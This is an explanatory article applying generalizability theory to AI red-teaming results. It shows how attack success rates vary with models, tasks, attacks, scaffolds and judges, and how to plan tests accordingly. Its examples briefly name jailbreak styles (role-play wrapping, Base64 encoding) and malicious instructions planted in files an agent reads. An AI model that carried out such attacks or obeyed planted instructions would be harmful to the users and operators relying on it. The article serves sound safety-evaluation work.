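# How far AI safety scores generalize: variance across models, tasks, attacks and scaffolds

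## What does a robustness score claim beyond the test that produced it?

Psychologists developed generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, to study how far a score from an educational or behavioural test under one set of conditions represents the scores that other conditions would have given. The same problem arises in AI safety testing, where developers, customers and regulators often treat the result of one test as a fact about a model.

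Much of that testing is red teaming, in which people or programs try to make an AI system do something its developer wants it not to do, such as give instructions for building a weapon. Evaluators usually summarise the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of attack goals, judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. A higher rate means less robustness. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that red teaming traditionally supplied qualitative information about weaknesses, and that evaluators now routinely use its success rates to argue that one system is safer than another.

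In a hypothetical but typical evaluation, an evaluator collects 100 harmful requests (the tasks) and rewrites each with four jailbreaks, which are attacks that transform a request to make the model more likely to comply. One jailbreak appends an instruction to open the answer with an agreeable phrase, and another encodes the request in Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. She sends each of the 400 prompts to the model once, through a plain chat interface. A second language model reads the responses and marks 20 of them as harmful, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 5%. She publishes a summary saying that the model resists 95% of attacks, and a reader concludes that the model is robust.

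The second language model is the judge, which decides whether a response counts as a failure. The judge can also be a person or a simple rule that searches for particular phrases. The chat interface is a minimal scaffold, the software around a model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and steps. A coding agent built on the same model has a much more extensive scaffold, which lets the model open files, run commands and read web pages. An attacker can plant instructions in the files, the command output or the web pages. The reader's conclusion assumes that these differences in judge and scaffold don't matter.

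| Condition | What the evaluator held constant | What the reader assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 requests from one collection | The model would resist other harmful requests equally well |
| Attacks | Four known jailbreaks | Other attacks, including future ones, would do no better |
| Scaffold | A plain chat interface | Tools, memory and different standing instructions would make no difference |
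| Judge | One language model with one set of grading instructions | Another competent judge would mark about the same number of failures |
| Attempts | One per prompt | An attacker gets a single try |

The assumption about attempts is the easiest to check. If an attack works one time in twenty and each try is independent, an attacker who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

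Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive statements from inferential and evaluative claims, using a medical trial as their comparison. The survival rate among the trial's participants is a description. Expecting the same rate among patients in general is an inference. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which could be wrong even if the inference is right, for example because of side effects. Likewise, reporting that the judge marked 20 of 400 responses as harmful is a description, but calling the model robust is both an inference and an evaluation.

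Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the model together with the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and with what means) and the way the evaluator samples, so it is not a property of the model. Changing any of the other factors can change the rate even when the model stays the same. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the rate even if the attack is unchanged.

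### When a change of attack reverses the ranking

If a change of conditions shifted every model's score by the same amount, the absolute rates would be wrong for the new conditions, but the models' ranking would stay the same. When conditions affect models differently, the ranking can change too, which is a more serious problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two models face two attacks, one that wraps the request in a role-play and one that encodes it.

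| | Role-play attack | Encoding attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 24% | 14% |
| Model B | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Average | 9% | 17% | 13% |

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely such figures spread. Here the spread has several sources. On average, the two models' rates differ by two points, and the encoding attack's success rate is eight points higher than the role-play's. There is also an interaction, a difference between models that changes with the condition. The encoding attack raises A's rate by twenty points but lowers B's by four. Without the interaction, it would raise both rates by eight points, and A would trail B by two points under either attack.

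Model A scores ten points higher than model B on robustness to the role-play attack, but fourteen points lower on robustness to the encoding attack. An evaluator who ran only one of these attacks would therefore rank the models in the opposite order from an evaluator who ran only the other. Adding more tasks would only make each evaluator more confident in their ranking. Averaging the two scores doesn't help much either, because it makes the models look nearly equal when they have quite different weaknesses.

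Measurement specialists encountered this problem with human test-takers long before anyone attacked a language model. In *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, Shavelson (1991) works through invented data in which four observers time soldiers as they load, unjam and unload a revolver. Soldier 1 might be faster than soldier 4 by the first observer's times but slower by the fourth observer's. Shavelson notes that an interaction between soldier and observer can also change the gap between two soldiers without reversing their order.

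### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older framework for such problems, treats a test score as the sum of a true score and an error. That single error term includes everything that makes one sitting differ from another, such as the choice of questions, the day and the grader's mood.

In the revolver example, an analyst who correlates the soldiers' total times on two occasions gets .97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Comparing their times across the three parts of the exercise gives .99. Either figure would make the test look excellent, but both calculations average over the observers, which hides the observers' disagreement about who was faster. The analyst also has no principled way to say which figure is right.

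Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of generalizability*, reinterpreted reliability as how adequately one can generalize from an observation to a universe of observations. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, identify this as the first article on the theory. According to Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, the essentials were largely complete in technical reports from 1960 and 1961, which Cronbach, Gleser and Rajaratnam turned into three journal articles. The same three and Nanda published the full treatment in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Most researchers date the theory from that book, though Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, allow that its origins could be traced to the 1920s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher published his methods for research workers.

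Generalizability theory takes most of its statistical methods from the analysis of variance, a family of methods for dividing the spread in a set of data among its sources. Experimenters usually use these methods to test whether an effect exists. Brennan explains that generalizability theory uses no hypothesis tests and focuses on how large each source of variation is. An analyst can then replace a single error term with separate amounts for questions, graders, occasions and their interactions.

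The other addition was conceptual, and it is more relevant to someone reading the 95% figure. In a passage from the 1972 book that Shavelson and Webb reproduce, Cronbach and colleagues argue that people who make decisions from test scores almost never care about the particular questions, tester or moment, and that others would have served them just as well. Ideally, they would have the test taker's average over all the observations they would accept, and they use their one score as if it were that average. Reliability, on this view, is how accurately the score stands in for the average.

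### The terms of a generalizability analysis

*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) introduces the theory's vocabulary with the example of an investigator who wants to measure writing proficiency. People write essays in response to several prompts, and several raters grade the essays. The example carries over fairly directly to safety testing, with models in place of writers, tasks in place of prompts, and judges in place of raters.

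The object of measurement is whatever the score should describe. In the writing test it is a person. In a safety test it may be a model alone or a model with its scaffold, and the evaluator has to decide which. A company buying a finished coding agent wants a score for the combination. A developer choosing a model to build on wants a score for the model and treats the scaffold as one more condition that could change.

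A facet is a kind of test condition that can vary, such as task, attack, scaffold, judge or run (one repetition of the same test). Variation across facets is potential error. The object of measurement is not a facet, because the test is meant to detect differences between objects.

The universe of generalization is the full set of conditions to which a claim should extend, and the universe score is the average score an object would get over that whole set. Evaluators can't observe this score, so they estimate it from a sample of conditions. The term replaces classical theory's "true score" because the same object has a different score for each universe. In Brennan's example, one investigator might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another cares about the grades that high school teachers would give, and both choices are valid. Similarly, one evaluator's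 universe of attacks may consist of jailbreaks that anybody can copy from a website, while another's may include weeks of effort by professionals. A model can have a low ASR in the first universe and a high ASR in the second without contradiction, but the results will seem to conflict if both evaluators publish only a percentage.

A facet is random if the tested conditions stand for a larger set, and fixed if the claim covers only the conditions tested. If an investigator would repeat the writing test with new raters but always the same essay prompts, raters are random and prompts are fixed. Fixing the prompts makes the scores more dependable, because variation from the choice of prompts no longer counts as error, but the investigator cannot logically infer how the writers would do on other prompts. Fixing every facet would eliminate error entirely. Brennan treats that as a sign that something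 has gone wrong, because each repetition would be the identical test, with nothing left to generalize to.

A 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar questions.

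An analysis can treat a facet as random even when its sample was not drawn at random. Brennan concedes that the assumption of random sampling from an infinite universe is seldom if ever literally true, but defends it as a useful idealization. The idealization fits attacks less well than essay prompts. Evaluators tend to pick attacks that are public, cheap to run or already famous, and developers may have trained their models against those same attacks. Evaluators also have no list of all possible attacks to sample from.

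The evaluator with the 5% result used one scaffold and one judge, so her data contain no information about how much the rate varies between scaffolds or between judges. She can justifiably treat those two facets only as fixed. Her four attacks provide a little information about variation between attacks. A reader who calls the model robust implicitly treats every facet of her test as random.

How the evaluator combines the conditions also matters. In a crossed design, the evaluator pairs every condition of one facet with every condition of another, as when all models face all attacks on all tasks. In a nested design, each condition of one facet gets its own set of conditions from another, as when a red team develops new attacks for each model. Nesting attacks within models may be realistic, since real attackers adapt to their target. But if the attacks on one model mostly fail, the evaluator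 cannot tell whether they were weak in general or whether this model in particular resists them. A crossed design would separate these explanations, because the other models would have faced the same attacks.

A generalizability study, or G study, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and each interaction. These amounts are called variance components, and the next section gives the equations for them. A decision study, or D study, uses the components to calculate how dependable a planned test would be with a given number of tasks, attacks and judges. According to Shavelson, testers can keep a single condition of a facet that contributes very little variation, but should sample more conditions of a facet that contributes a lot and average over them. Adding conditions of the wrong facet helps little. For example, doubling the number of essay prompts does not reduce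 the error that arises when raters rank the writers differently overall.

### Reliability and validity

These methods all address reliability, which is whether a result would recur under other acceptable conditions. Validity is whether the test measures the right thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. A thermometer that fluctuates at random is no use either, so reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

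Chouldechova and colleagues, whose main concern is validity, propose a deliberately absurd safety test in which a response counts as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two judges would agree on every response, and the attack success rate might hold steady across thousands of tasks and attacks, but it would have no bearing on safety. Real tests fail in less obvious ways. Most jailbreaking studies, for example, equate safety with refusing harmful requests, which critics increasingly question.

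The two problems are easiest to confuse when judges make systematic errors. If one judge is more lenient than others, an evaluator who samples several judges will see the leniency as variation between them. If all the judges share a blind spot, for instance because they are all versions of the same language model, their verdicts will agree and the variance component for judges will be small. Adding more judges of the same sort will not expose the blind spot. Someone has to compare the verdicts with an outside standard, such as careful decisions by human experts.

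The choice of universe also affects validity. One of Kaur's requirements for any inference from a test to deployment is that the test inputs represent what the system will meet in use. Even a large sample fails this requirement if it comes from the wrong universe. A bank could test its customer-service assistant on hundreds of requests for weapon designs, with dozens of attacks and several good judges, and obtain a dependable score. But the bank might actually be worried that a customer could talk the assistant into revealing someone else's account details, and the score doesn't cover that risk because the universe included no such requests.

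## How is the variation in red-team results split into components?

In the earlier example with two models and two attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) depended on the model, on the attack, and on how the two happened to combine. Generalizability theory writes such a score as a sum. The sum starts from an overall average and adds an effect for each source, which is the amount by which that particular model or attack moves the score up or down. The variance of an effect is its variance component. For models and attacks alone, the sum is

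X_ma = μ + ν_m + ν_a + ν_ma,e

Here X_ma is the ASR of model m under attack a, and μ is the grand mean, the average over all models and all attacks in the universe. The model effect ν_m is model m's average over all attacks minus μ, and the attack effect ν_a is attack a's average over all models minus μ. The remainder, ν_ma,e, combines the interaction between model and attack with noise (the e stands for error).

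Since the effects are differences between averages, each of them averages out to zero. Brennan shows that random sampling also makes them uncorrelated, so their variances simply add up:

σ²(X_ma) = σ²_m + σ²_a + σ²_ma,e

The scores don't have to follow a bell curve for this to hold.

### Fifteen components

Red-team results usually vary by task and scaffold too. If an evaluator runs every model on every task with every attack in every scaffold, the same reasoning gives fifteen components:

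- four for single sources: σ²_m, σ²_t, σ²_a, σ²_s
- six for pairs: σ²_mt, σ²_ma, σ²_ms, σ²_ta, σ²_ts, σ²_as
- four for triples: σ²_mta, σ²_mts, σ²_mas, σ²_tas
- one for all four at once, together with noise: σ²_mtas,e

Only σ²_m describes how the models differ overall. Seven of the other components have an m in the subscript and measure interactions that can change the order of the models. The remaining seven have no m and measure effects that make the test harder or easier for every model alike.

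The full design requires 15,000 runs for five models, 100 tasks, ten attacks and three scaffolds, and no published red-team study seems to have crossed all four factors.

Even 15,000 runs would not separate the last component from noise if each combination were run only once. Suppose a model writes a phishing email in its only run under one attack in one scaffold. The model may have a specific weakness there, or it may have produced an unlucky answer that it wouldn't repeat. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that only repeated trials of the same combination can distinguish these two explanations. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) had this problem with leaderboards for AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Their data rarely contain repeats, so they leave the interaction of task, model and scaffold in one residual term with the noise.

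Five of the components come up constantly in red teaming.

σ²_m is the variance of the models' universe scores, here their average ASRs over every task, attack and scaffold in the universe. For an evaluator who wants to know which model is more robust, this is the signal.

σ²_a is the spread in strength between attacks, measured against the average model. It is large if the universe includes both a feeble encoding trick and an attack that breaks nearly everything. A large σ²_a is no evidence about which model is safer, but it means that an ASR depends heavily on which attacks the evaluator happened to pick.

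σ²_ma measures how far the models' relative standing changes from one attack to another, as it did between the role-play and encoding attacks in the earlier example.

σ²_mt is the same thing for tasks. One model might refuse every question about explosives and readily help with fraud, while another does the reverse. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a model that has memorised one specific test question. The safety counterpart would be a model whose training data included the requests from a public benchmark, so that it refuses those requests but not similar ones.

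σ²_ms measures how far the models' relative standing changes with the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) has a small example, though it concerns capability and not safety. Three models attempted 15 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in each of four scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished one task ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 in three scaffolds and three tasks ahead in the fourth. GPT-4o tied with Haiku in one scaffold, tied with Sonnet in another, came between them in a third and finished last in the remaining one. A leaderboard that used a single scaffold would have published whichever of these orders its scaffold produced. But each model tried each task only once per scaffold, so a gap of one task out of 15 could easily be noise.

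The model-scaffold interaction variance, σ²_ms, is error for a developer choosing a model to build on. Hardy and colleagues count it as signal for someone buying a finished agent, adding it to the model variance, σ²_m, and the scaffold variance, σ²_s.

### Estimating the components from a table

An evaluator can't observe the universe averages, so she has to estimate the components from a sample. Suppose she runs three models against the same four attacks and gets these invented success rates.

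| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The grand mean is 0.40. Subtracting it from the row averages gives model effects of −0.10, −0.05 and +0.15. Subtracting it from the column averages gives attack effects of −0.20, 0, 0 and +0.20. If there were no interaction and no noise, every cell would equal the grand mean plus its model effect and its attack effect. For model B under attack 4, that sum is 0.40 − 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.55. The actual rate is 0.40, so the residual is −0.15, and model B resists attack 4, the strongest attack on average, better than predicted. Its residual under attack 2 is +0.15, so it resists that attack worse than predicted.

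Next she squares the effects and adds the squares over all twelve cells. Each model effect appears in four cells, so the models' sum of squares is 4 × (0.0100 + 0.0025 + 0.0225) = 0.14. Each attack effect appears in three cells, so the attacks' sum is 3 × (0.04 + 0 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.24. The squared residuals add up to 0.08. She then divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary freely once the averages are known, to get a mean square.

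| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.14 | 2 | 0.0700 | σ²_ma,e + 4σ²_m | σ²_m = 0.0142 |
| Attacks | 0.24 | 3 | 0.0800 | σ²_ma,e + 3σ²_a | σ²_a = 0.0222 |
| Residual | 0.08 | 6 | 0.0133 | σ²_ma,e | σ²_ma,e = 0.0133 |

The models' mean square is not yet a variance component, because it contains some residual variance as well as the real differences between models. Even three equally robust models would get somewhat different averages from four attacks, since interaction and noise would not cancel exactly. The expected mean square is the average value the mean square would take over many repetitions of the study, and its formula gives the exact mixture. The 4 in the first row is the number of attacks, and the 3 in the second is the number of models.

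She sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves the equations, starting with the residual. The residual component equals its mean square, 0.0133. The model component is (0.0700 − 0.0133) / 4 = 0.0142, and the attack component is (0.0800 − 0.0133) / 3 = 0.0222. With more facets there are more equations, but the procedure is the same.

The three components add up to 0.0497. Attacks account for 45% of that, models for 28% and the residual for 27%. The success rate of one attack on one model therefore reflects the attack more than the model.

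The residual could be mostly interaction or mostly noise, and what the evaluator should do next depends on which it is. If each rate in the table summarised 20 independent attempts, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.01, which is most of the 0.0133 residual, and more attempts with the same four attacks would help. With 200 attempts per rate, chance would produce only about 0.001, so nearly all of the residual would be interaction. More attempts would then do almost nothing, and she would need more attacks.

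Estimates from a table this small are very rough. Shavelson and Webb's formula for the sampling variance of an estimate gives σ²_m a standard error of about 0.018, which is larger than the estimate itself. Real studies also produce rough estimates. With five models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) obtained a generalizability coefficient (defined below) of 0.251 for a set of safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

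Estimates of these variances can be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. The estimate of σ²_m is negative whenever the residual mean square is larger than the models' mean square. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. Shavelson and Webb note that this biases the estimates, and that a negative value may also be a sign that the analyst has chosen the wrong statistical model for the data.

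### Relative and absolute error

How far the evaluator can trust the averages in the right-hand column depends on whether she wants to rank the models or state their success rates.

Suppose she had used a weaker fourth attack, one that lowered every model's rate under attack 4 by 20 points. The averages would fall to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50. Every model would look five points more robust, but the gaps between them would be exactly as before. This is why σ²_a drops out of rankings. All the models faced the same attacks, so an unusually easy or hard set shifts them all together. Only the residual part can change their relative standing, and averaging over n_a attacks divides its variance by n_a. The relative error variance is therefore

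σ²_δ = σ²_ma,e / n_a = 0.0133 / 4 = 0.0033

If she wants to say that model A has an ASR of 30%, the strength of the sampled attacks does matter, since another four attacks might have been much stronger. Absolute error is the difference between a model's observed average and its universe score, and its variance includes both terms:

σ²_Δ = (σ²_a + σ²_ma,e) / n_a = (0.0222 + 0.0133) / 4 = 0.0089

Taking square roots gives standard errors of 5.8 percentage points for relative standing and 9.4 points for absolute level. One standard error either way is a rough 68% interval, so model A's 30% could plausibly be anything from 21% to 39% over the whole universe of attacks.

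Each kind of error has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in observed relative standings that reflects universe scores:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_δ)

The index of dependability puts absolute error in the denominator:

Φ = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_Δ)

With four attacks, Eρ² is 0.0142 / 0.0175 = 0.81 and Φ is 0.0142 / 0.0231 = 0.61. Both coefficients can be calculated for other numbers of attacks from the same components.

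| Attacks | Relative error variance | Absolute error variance | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0133 | 0.0356 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.0033 | 0.0089 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.0036 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

So it takes about ten attacks to make the success rates as dependable as the ranking is with four. Φ can never exceed Eρ², because absolute error includes all of the relative error.

Brennan interprets Eρ² as approximately the correlation to expect between the results of two tests of the same kind. An Eρ² of 0.81 means that if a second evaluator tested the same models with four other attacks from the same universe, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.81. For a simple crossed table like this one, the estimate is identical to Cronbach's alpha, the reliability statistic that psychologists routinely report for questionnaires.

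A rater can rank cases well even when its absolute scores are useless. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) used 880 language-model raters, each a combination of model, wording and scoring choices, to score 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. In their typical configurations, two of the underlying models were almost equally good at ranking people with a positive screening result above people without one. For every 100 people, the first would flag 24 and the second 80. This difference came almost entirely from a constant offset, since the second model gave everyone higher scores. Such an offset is a main effect of the rater, the counterpart of σ²_a, and it affects who crosses a fixed threshold. The dependability of scores from a single configuration was only 0.11. A safety policy that blocks release above a certain ASR would have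 the same problem if one evaluator used stronger attacks than another.

Φ can be too pessimistic for decisions with a threshold. Brennan describes a version that adds the squared distance between the grand mean and the threshold to both the numerator and the denominator. If the three models had to stay below an ASR of 10%, this index would be about 0.9 with four attacks, because their average of 40% is far enough above the limit that few verdicts would be close. With a threshold of 40%, the distance is zero and the index equals the ordinary Φ of 0.61.

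Both coefficients also depend on which models are compared. If σ²_m were a tenth as large, as it might be for three versions of the same model, Eρ² with four attacks would fall from 0.81 to 0.30, while the standard error would stay at 5.8 points. Brennan therefore advises analysts to report the error variances alongside the coefficients. Readers can then compare the standard error with whatever difference between models matters in practice.

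### Conditions that the table leaves out

All twelve rates in the example came from one scaffold, so the evaluator cannot estimate σ²_ms separately. The interaction still affects her data. A model that suits this scaffold has lower rates under all four attacks, and her calculation includes that advantage in the model effect. Her estimate of σ²_m is therefore an estimate of σ²_m + σ²_ms.

Using a single scaffold is harmless if she only wants to make claims about that scaffold, but her coefficient is too high for claims about scaffolds in general. Suppose that 0.0050 of the 0.0142 were really model-by-scaffold interaction. That part would then count as error, and Eρ² would be 0.0092 / 0.0175 = 0.52 instead of 0.81. She could not detect this from the table. Specialists call this "the problem of one", according to *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a training module from the National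 Council on Measurement in Education. The same problem arises if she uses a single judge.

### When each model gets its own attacks

When a red team tailors its attacks to each model, attacks are nested in models, and the equation has one term fewer:

X_ma = μ + ν_m + ν_a:m

The colon in a:m means "nested within". The new term ν_a:m combines an attack's general strength with its specific effect on this one model. Its variance is σ²_a + σ²_ma,e, and the evaluator can't separate the two parts because she never sees the same attack on two models.

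This distorts rankings. In the table above, all four attacks succeed less often against model A than against model C. But suppose one team had tested A with attacks 3 and 4 while another tested C with attacks 1 and 2. The average attack success rate would have been 45% for A and 40% for C, so C would have looked more robust. When all models face the same attacks, differences in attack strength cancel out of the comparison. Hardy and colleagues note that such effects cancel only if everything being compared is tested under the same conditions, with the same weights. They therefore don't cancel on a leaderboard where some models skipped the hardest tests.

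In a nested design, the relative error is therefore as large as the absolute error:

σ²_δ = σ²_Δ = (σ²_a + σ²_ma,e) / n_a

With the components from the example and four attacks per model, both variances are 0.0089 and both coefficients are 0.61. Absolute scores are no less dependable than before, but Eρ² has fallen from 0.81. Raising it back to 0.81 would take eleven separate attacks for each model, or 33 in total, compared with four when the models shared the same attacks.

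*Generalizability Theory in R* (Huebner and Lucht, 2019) analyses a small invented table of six people and four test items as both crossed and nested. The crossed analysis gives an Eρ² of 0.86 and a Φ of 0.59, and the nested analysis gives 0.40 for both. The fall to 0.40 exaggerates the effect of nesting. All six people answered the same items, so differences in item difficulty had not pushed their averages apart, but the nested analysis still subtracts an amount for such differences. The crossed components imply that a test with separate items for each person would reach 0.59. Making the same mistake with the three models and four attacks, which are also crossed, would give 0.49 instead of 0.61. An evaluator should use the nested formulas only for nested data.

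Nested data gives an evaluator only the sum of σ²_a and σ²_ma,e, so she can't tell how much a shared set of attacks would improve her ranking. With crossed data, she can estimate the two components separately and add them to predict how a nested test would perform. NCME therefore generally prefers a fully crossed design for the study that estimates the components.

The nested formulas also assume that each model's attacks are a random sample from one common universe. Tailored attacks break this assumption because a red team keeps the attacks that work on its target and discards the rest. If model B's red team is more skilled than model A's, the difference in skill raises all of B's rates together. That increase goes into ν_m, where it can't be distinguished from a real weakness of B, and more attacks by the same two teams wouldn't correct it. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an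 estimate of a precisely defined quantity, and they require any comparison of two rates to be conceptually coherent. Rates from tailored attacks could meet that requirement if the quantity were, for example, the success rate that a team of given skill achieves in a week of work on each model. The team and its budget, rather than the individual attacks, would then be held equal across models or sampled.

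The evaluator can also run every tailored attack on all of the models afterwards, which turns the nested data into a crossed table and separates σ²_a from σ²_ma,e again. But an attack developed against model A will probably work best on A, so the averages are fair only if each model was the target of equally many attacks from about equally skilled teams.

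## How does a decision study turn the components into a test plan?

The earlier calculation for one, four and ten attacks was a small decision study (D study). It had a single facet, so the evaluator only had to decide how many conditions to sample. With two facets, she also has to decide which kind of condition to add, because adding more of the wrong kind can leave the measurement error almost unchanged.

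Take an evaluator who wants to rank several models by how well they resist malicious instructions hidden in the files they work on. She uses one style of hidden instruction throughout, and runs every model once on each of n_t tasks in each of n_s scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient for her ranking is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mt/n_t + σ²_ms/n_s + σ²_mts,e/(n_t n_s))

The numerator is again the variance of the models' universe scores. The other three terms in the denominator add up to the relative error variance, σ²_δ:

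- σ²_mt/n_t is the error from the choice of tasks. Some models will happen to suit the sampled tasks, and a larger sample averages this luck out.
- σ²_ms/n_s is the same kind of error from the choice of scaffolds.
- σ²_mts,e/(n_t n_s) combines noise with whatever is peculiar to one model on one task in one scaffold. It shrinks with the total number of trials per model, a trial being one run of one task in one scaffold.

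As before, the components without an m do not affect the ranking. The formula also works with attacks or judges in place of scaffolds.

### The ceiling on adding tasks

Benchmark builders usually respond to noisy results by adding tasks. As n_t grows, the terms that contain it shrink towards zero, but σ²_ms/n_s does not contain n_t and stays where it was. The coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling:

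Eρ² → σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_ms/n_s)

Hardy and colleagues prove this result for agent evaluations. The algebra is standard in generalizability theory, and the same ceiling appears with any other facet the evaluator samples too thinly. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives the ceiling for benchmarks graded by a language model, with σ²_mj (the interaction between model and judge) in place of σ²_ms. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, two judges with 30 questions were as dependable as one judge with 77, at an Eρ² of 0.75. With one judge, no number of questions would have raised Eρ² to 0.80.

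Turning the ceiling around gives a quick check on any plan. To reach a target coefficient R with a finite number of tasks, the evaluator needs

n_s > (R / (1 − R)) × σ²_ms / σ²_m

If σ²_ms is half of σ²_m, a target of 0.80 requires more than two scaffolds and a target of 0.90 requires at least five, however many tasks the test includes.

### Spending 150 trials

Let the components be σ²_m = 1, σ²_mt = 2, σ²_ms = 0.5 and σ²_mts,e = 3.29. These invented values are on the log-odds scale, which the next section explains. The residual of 3.29 is the chance variation in a single pass-or-fail result on this scale.

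| Scaffolds | Tasks | Trials per model | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 25 | 150 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 0.80 |

With one scaffold, tripling the number of tasks from 50 to 150 raises the coefficient by only 0.03. Using the same 150 trials to run 50 tasks in three scaffolds raises it to 0.81. Even 15 tasks in two scaffolds (30 trials per model) give a slightly higher coefficient than unlimited tasks in one scaffold (0.670 against 0.667).

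The last row of the table shows that a test plan can also include too many scaffolds. It has only ten tasks, so the choice of tasks becomes the main source of error. If the total number of trials is the only limit, the best ratio of tasks to scaffolds equals the ratio of σ²_mt to σ²_ms. Woodward and Joe derived this result in 1973, according to *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources* (Sanders, Theunissen and Baas, 1989). Here the ratio is four to one, and 25 tasks with six scaffolds come close to it.

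A test with a coefficient of 0.81 can still fail to separate two models. The error variance of a difference between two models is 2σ²_δ, so the smallest difference distinguishable from error at the usual 95% level is about 1.96 × √(2σ²_δ). Anand recommends planning with this figure because it doesn't depend on σ²_m, which evaluators can rarely estimate well from the few models they test. For three scaffolds and 50 tasks, the figure is 1.33. Two models picked at random would typically differ by about 1.13, if universe scores are normally distributed with the assumed variance of 1. The evaluator could therefore trust the broad order of the models but would fail to separate many pairs.

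### The same data with a narrower claim

Everything so far treats scaffolds as random, so the claim covers scaffolds that nobody tested. A company that will deploy its agent in one particular scaffold doesn't need such a broad claim. For this company the scaffold is fixed, and a model that does unusually well in it really is the better choice. σ²_ms then moves from the error into the signal:

Eρ² = (σ²_m + σ²_ms) / (σ²_m + σ²_ms + (σ²_mt + σ²_mts,e)/n_t)

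With 50 tasks in that scaffold, the coefficient is 1.5 / 1.606 = 0.93. The evaluator who ranked models across scaffolds in general got 0.62 from the same data because that claim is broader. The company could cut its test to 15 tasks and still reach 0.80.

When a buyer is choosing between finished agents, each with its own scaffold, σ²_s also counts as signal. Hardy and colleagues then add σ²_ts/n_t to the error, because a sample of tasks may happen to suit one scaffold better than another.

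If the evaluator wants to report how often a model resists the hidden instructions, she needs the absolute error variance, which now has terms for both facets:

σ²_Δ = (σ²_t + σ²_mt)/n_t + (σ²_s + σ²_ms)/n_s + (σ²_ts + σ²_mts,e)/(n_t n_s)

Adding the invented values σ²_t = 4, σ²_s = 0.5 and σ²_ts = 1 to the example gives an index of dependability (Φ) of 0.67 for 50 tasks in three scaffolds, compared with the coefficient of 0.81 for ranking. With one scaffold, Φ cannot exceed 0.50, however many tasks are used.

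### Spreading tasks over benchmarks

Tasks from the same benchmark also share a subject, a format and a way of scoring, which may suit some models better than others. An evaluator who wants to generalize beyond one benchmark has to treat benchmarks as another facet, which adds the interactions σ²_mb and σ²_mbs, where b stands for benchmark.

With N tasks in total, divided equally among n_b benchmarks, the relative error variance is

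σ²_δ = σ²_ms/n_s + (σ²_mb + σ²_mbs/n_s)/n_b + (σ²_mt + σ²_mts,e/n_s)/N

Only the middle term depends on n_b. Hardy and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget of tasks yields a more dependable ranking when evaluators spread it over more benchmarks, as long as the middle term is not zero. In the running example, if σ²_mb is 0.4 and σ²_mbs is 0.3, the coefficient is 0.58 for 50 tasks from one benchmark, tried in three scaffolds. It rises to 0.75 for ten tasks from each of five benchmarks, with the same number of trials.

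The same argument applies to collections of harmful requests. Fifty requests about weapons reveal little about how a model handles fraud or harassment, and ten requests from each of five areas would support a broader claim. But the argument assumes that the additional benchmarks distinguish models about as well as the original one and cost nothing to set up. If a new benchmark is so easy that every model passes, including it moves the models' average scores closer together without adding information about how the models differ.

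### When a scaffold costs more than a task

Counting trials is only a rough guide to cost. The evaluator may need a week to install a scaffold, connect it to every model and fix what breaks, and an hour to write a task. Sanders and colleagues therefore set a limit on total spending instead of on the number of observations. In the notation used here, the plan has to satisfy

c_t n_t + c_s n_s + c_ts n_t n_s ≤ budget

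where c_t is the cost of preparing a task, c_s the cost of preparing a scaffold, and c_ts the cost of running all the models on one task in one scaffold.

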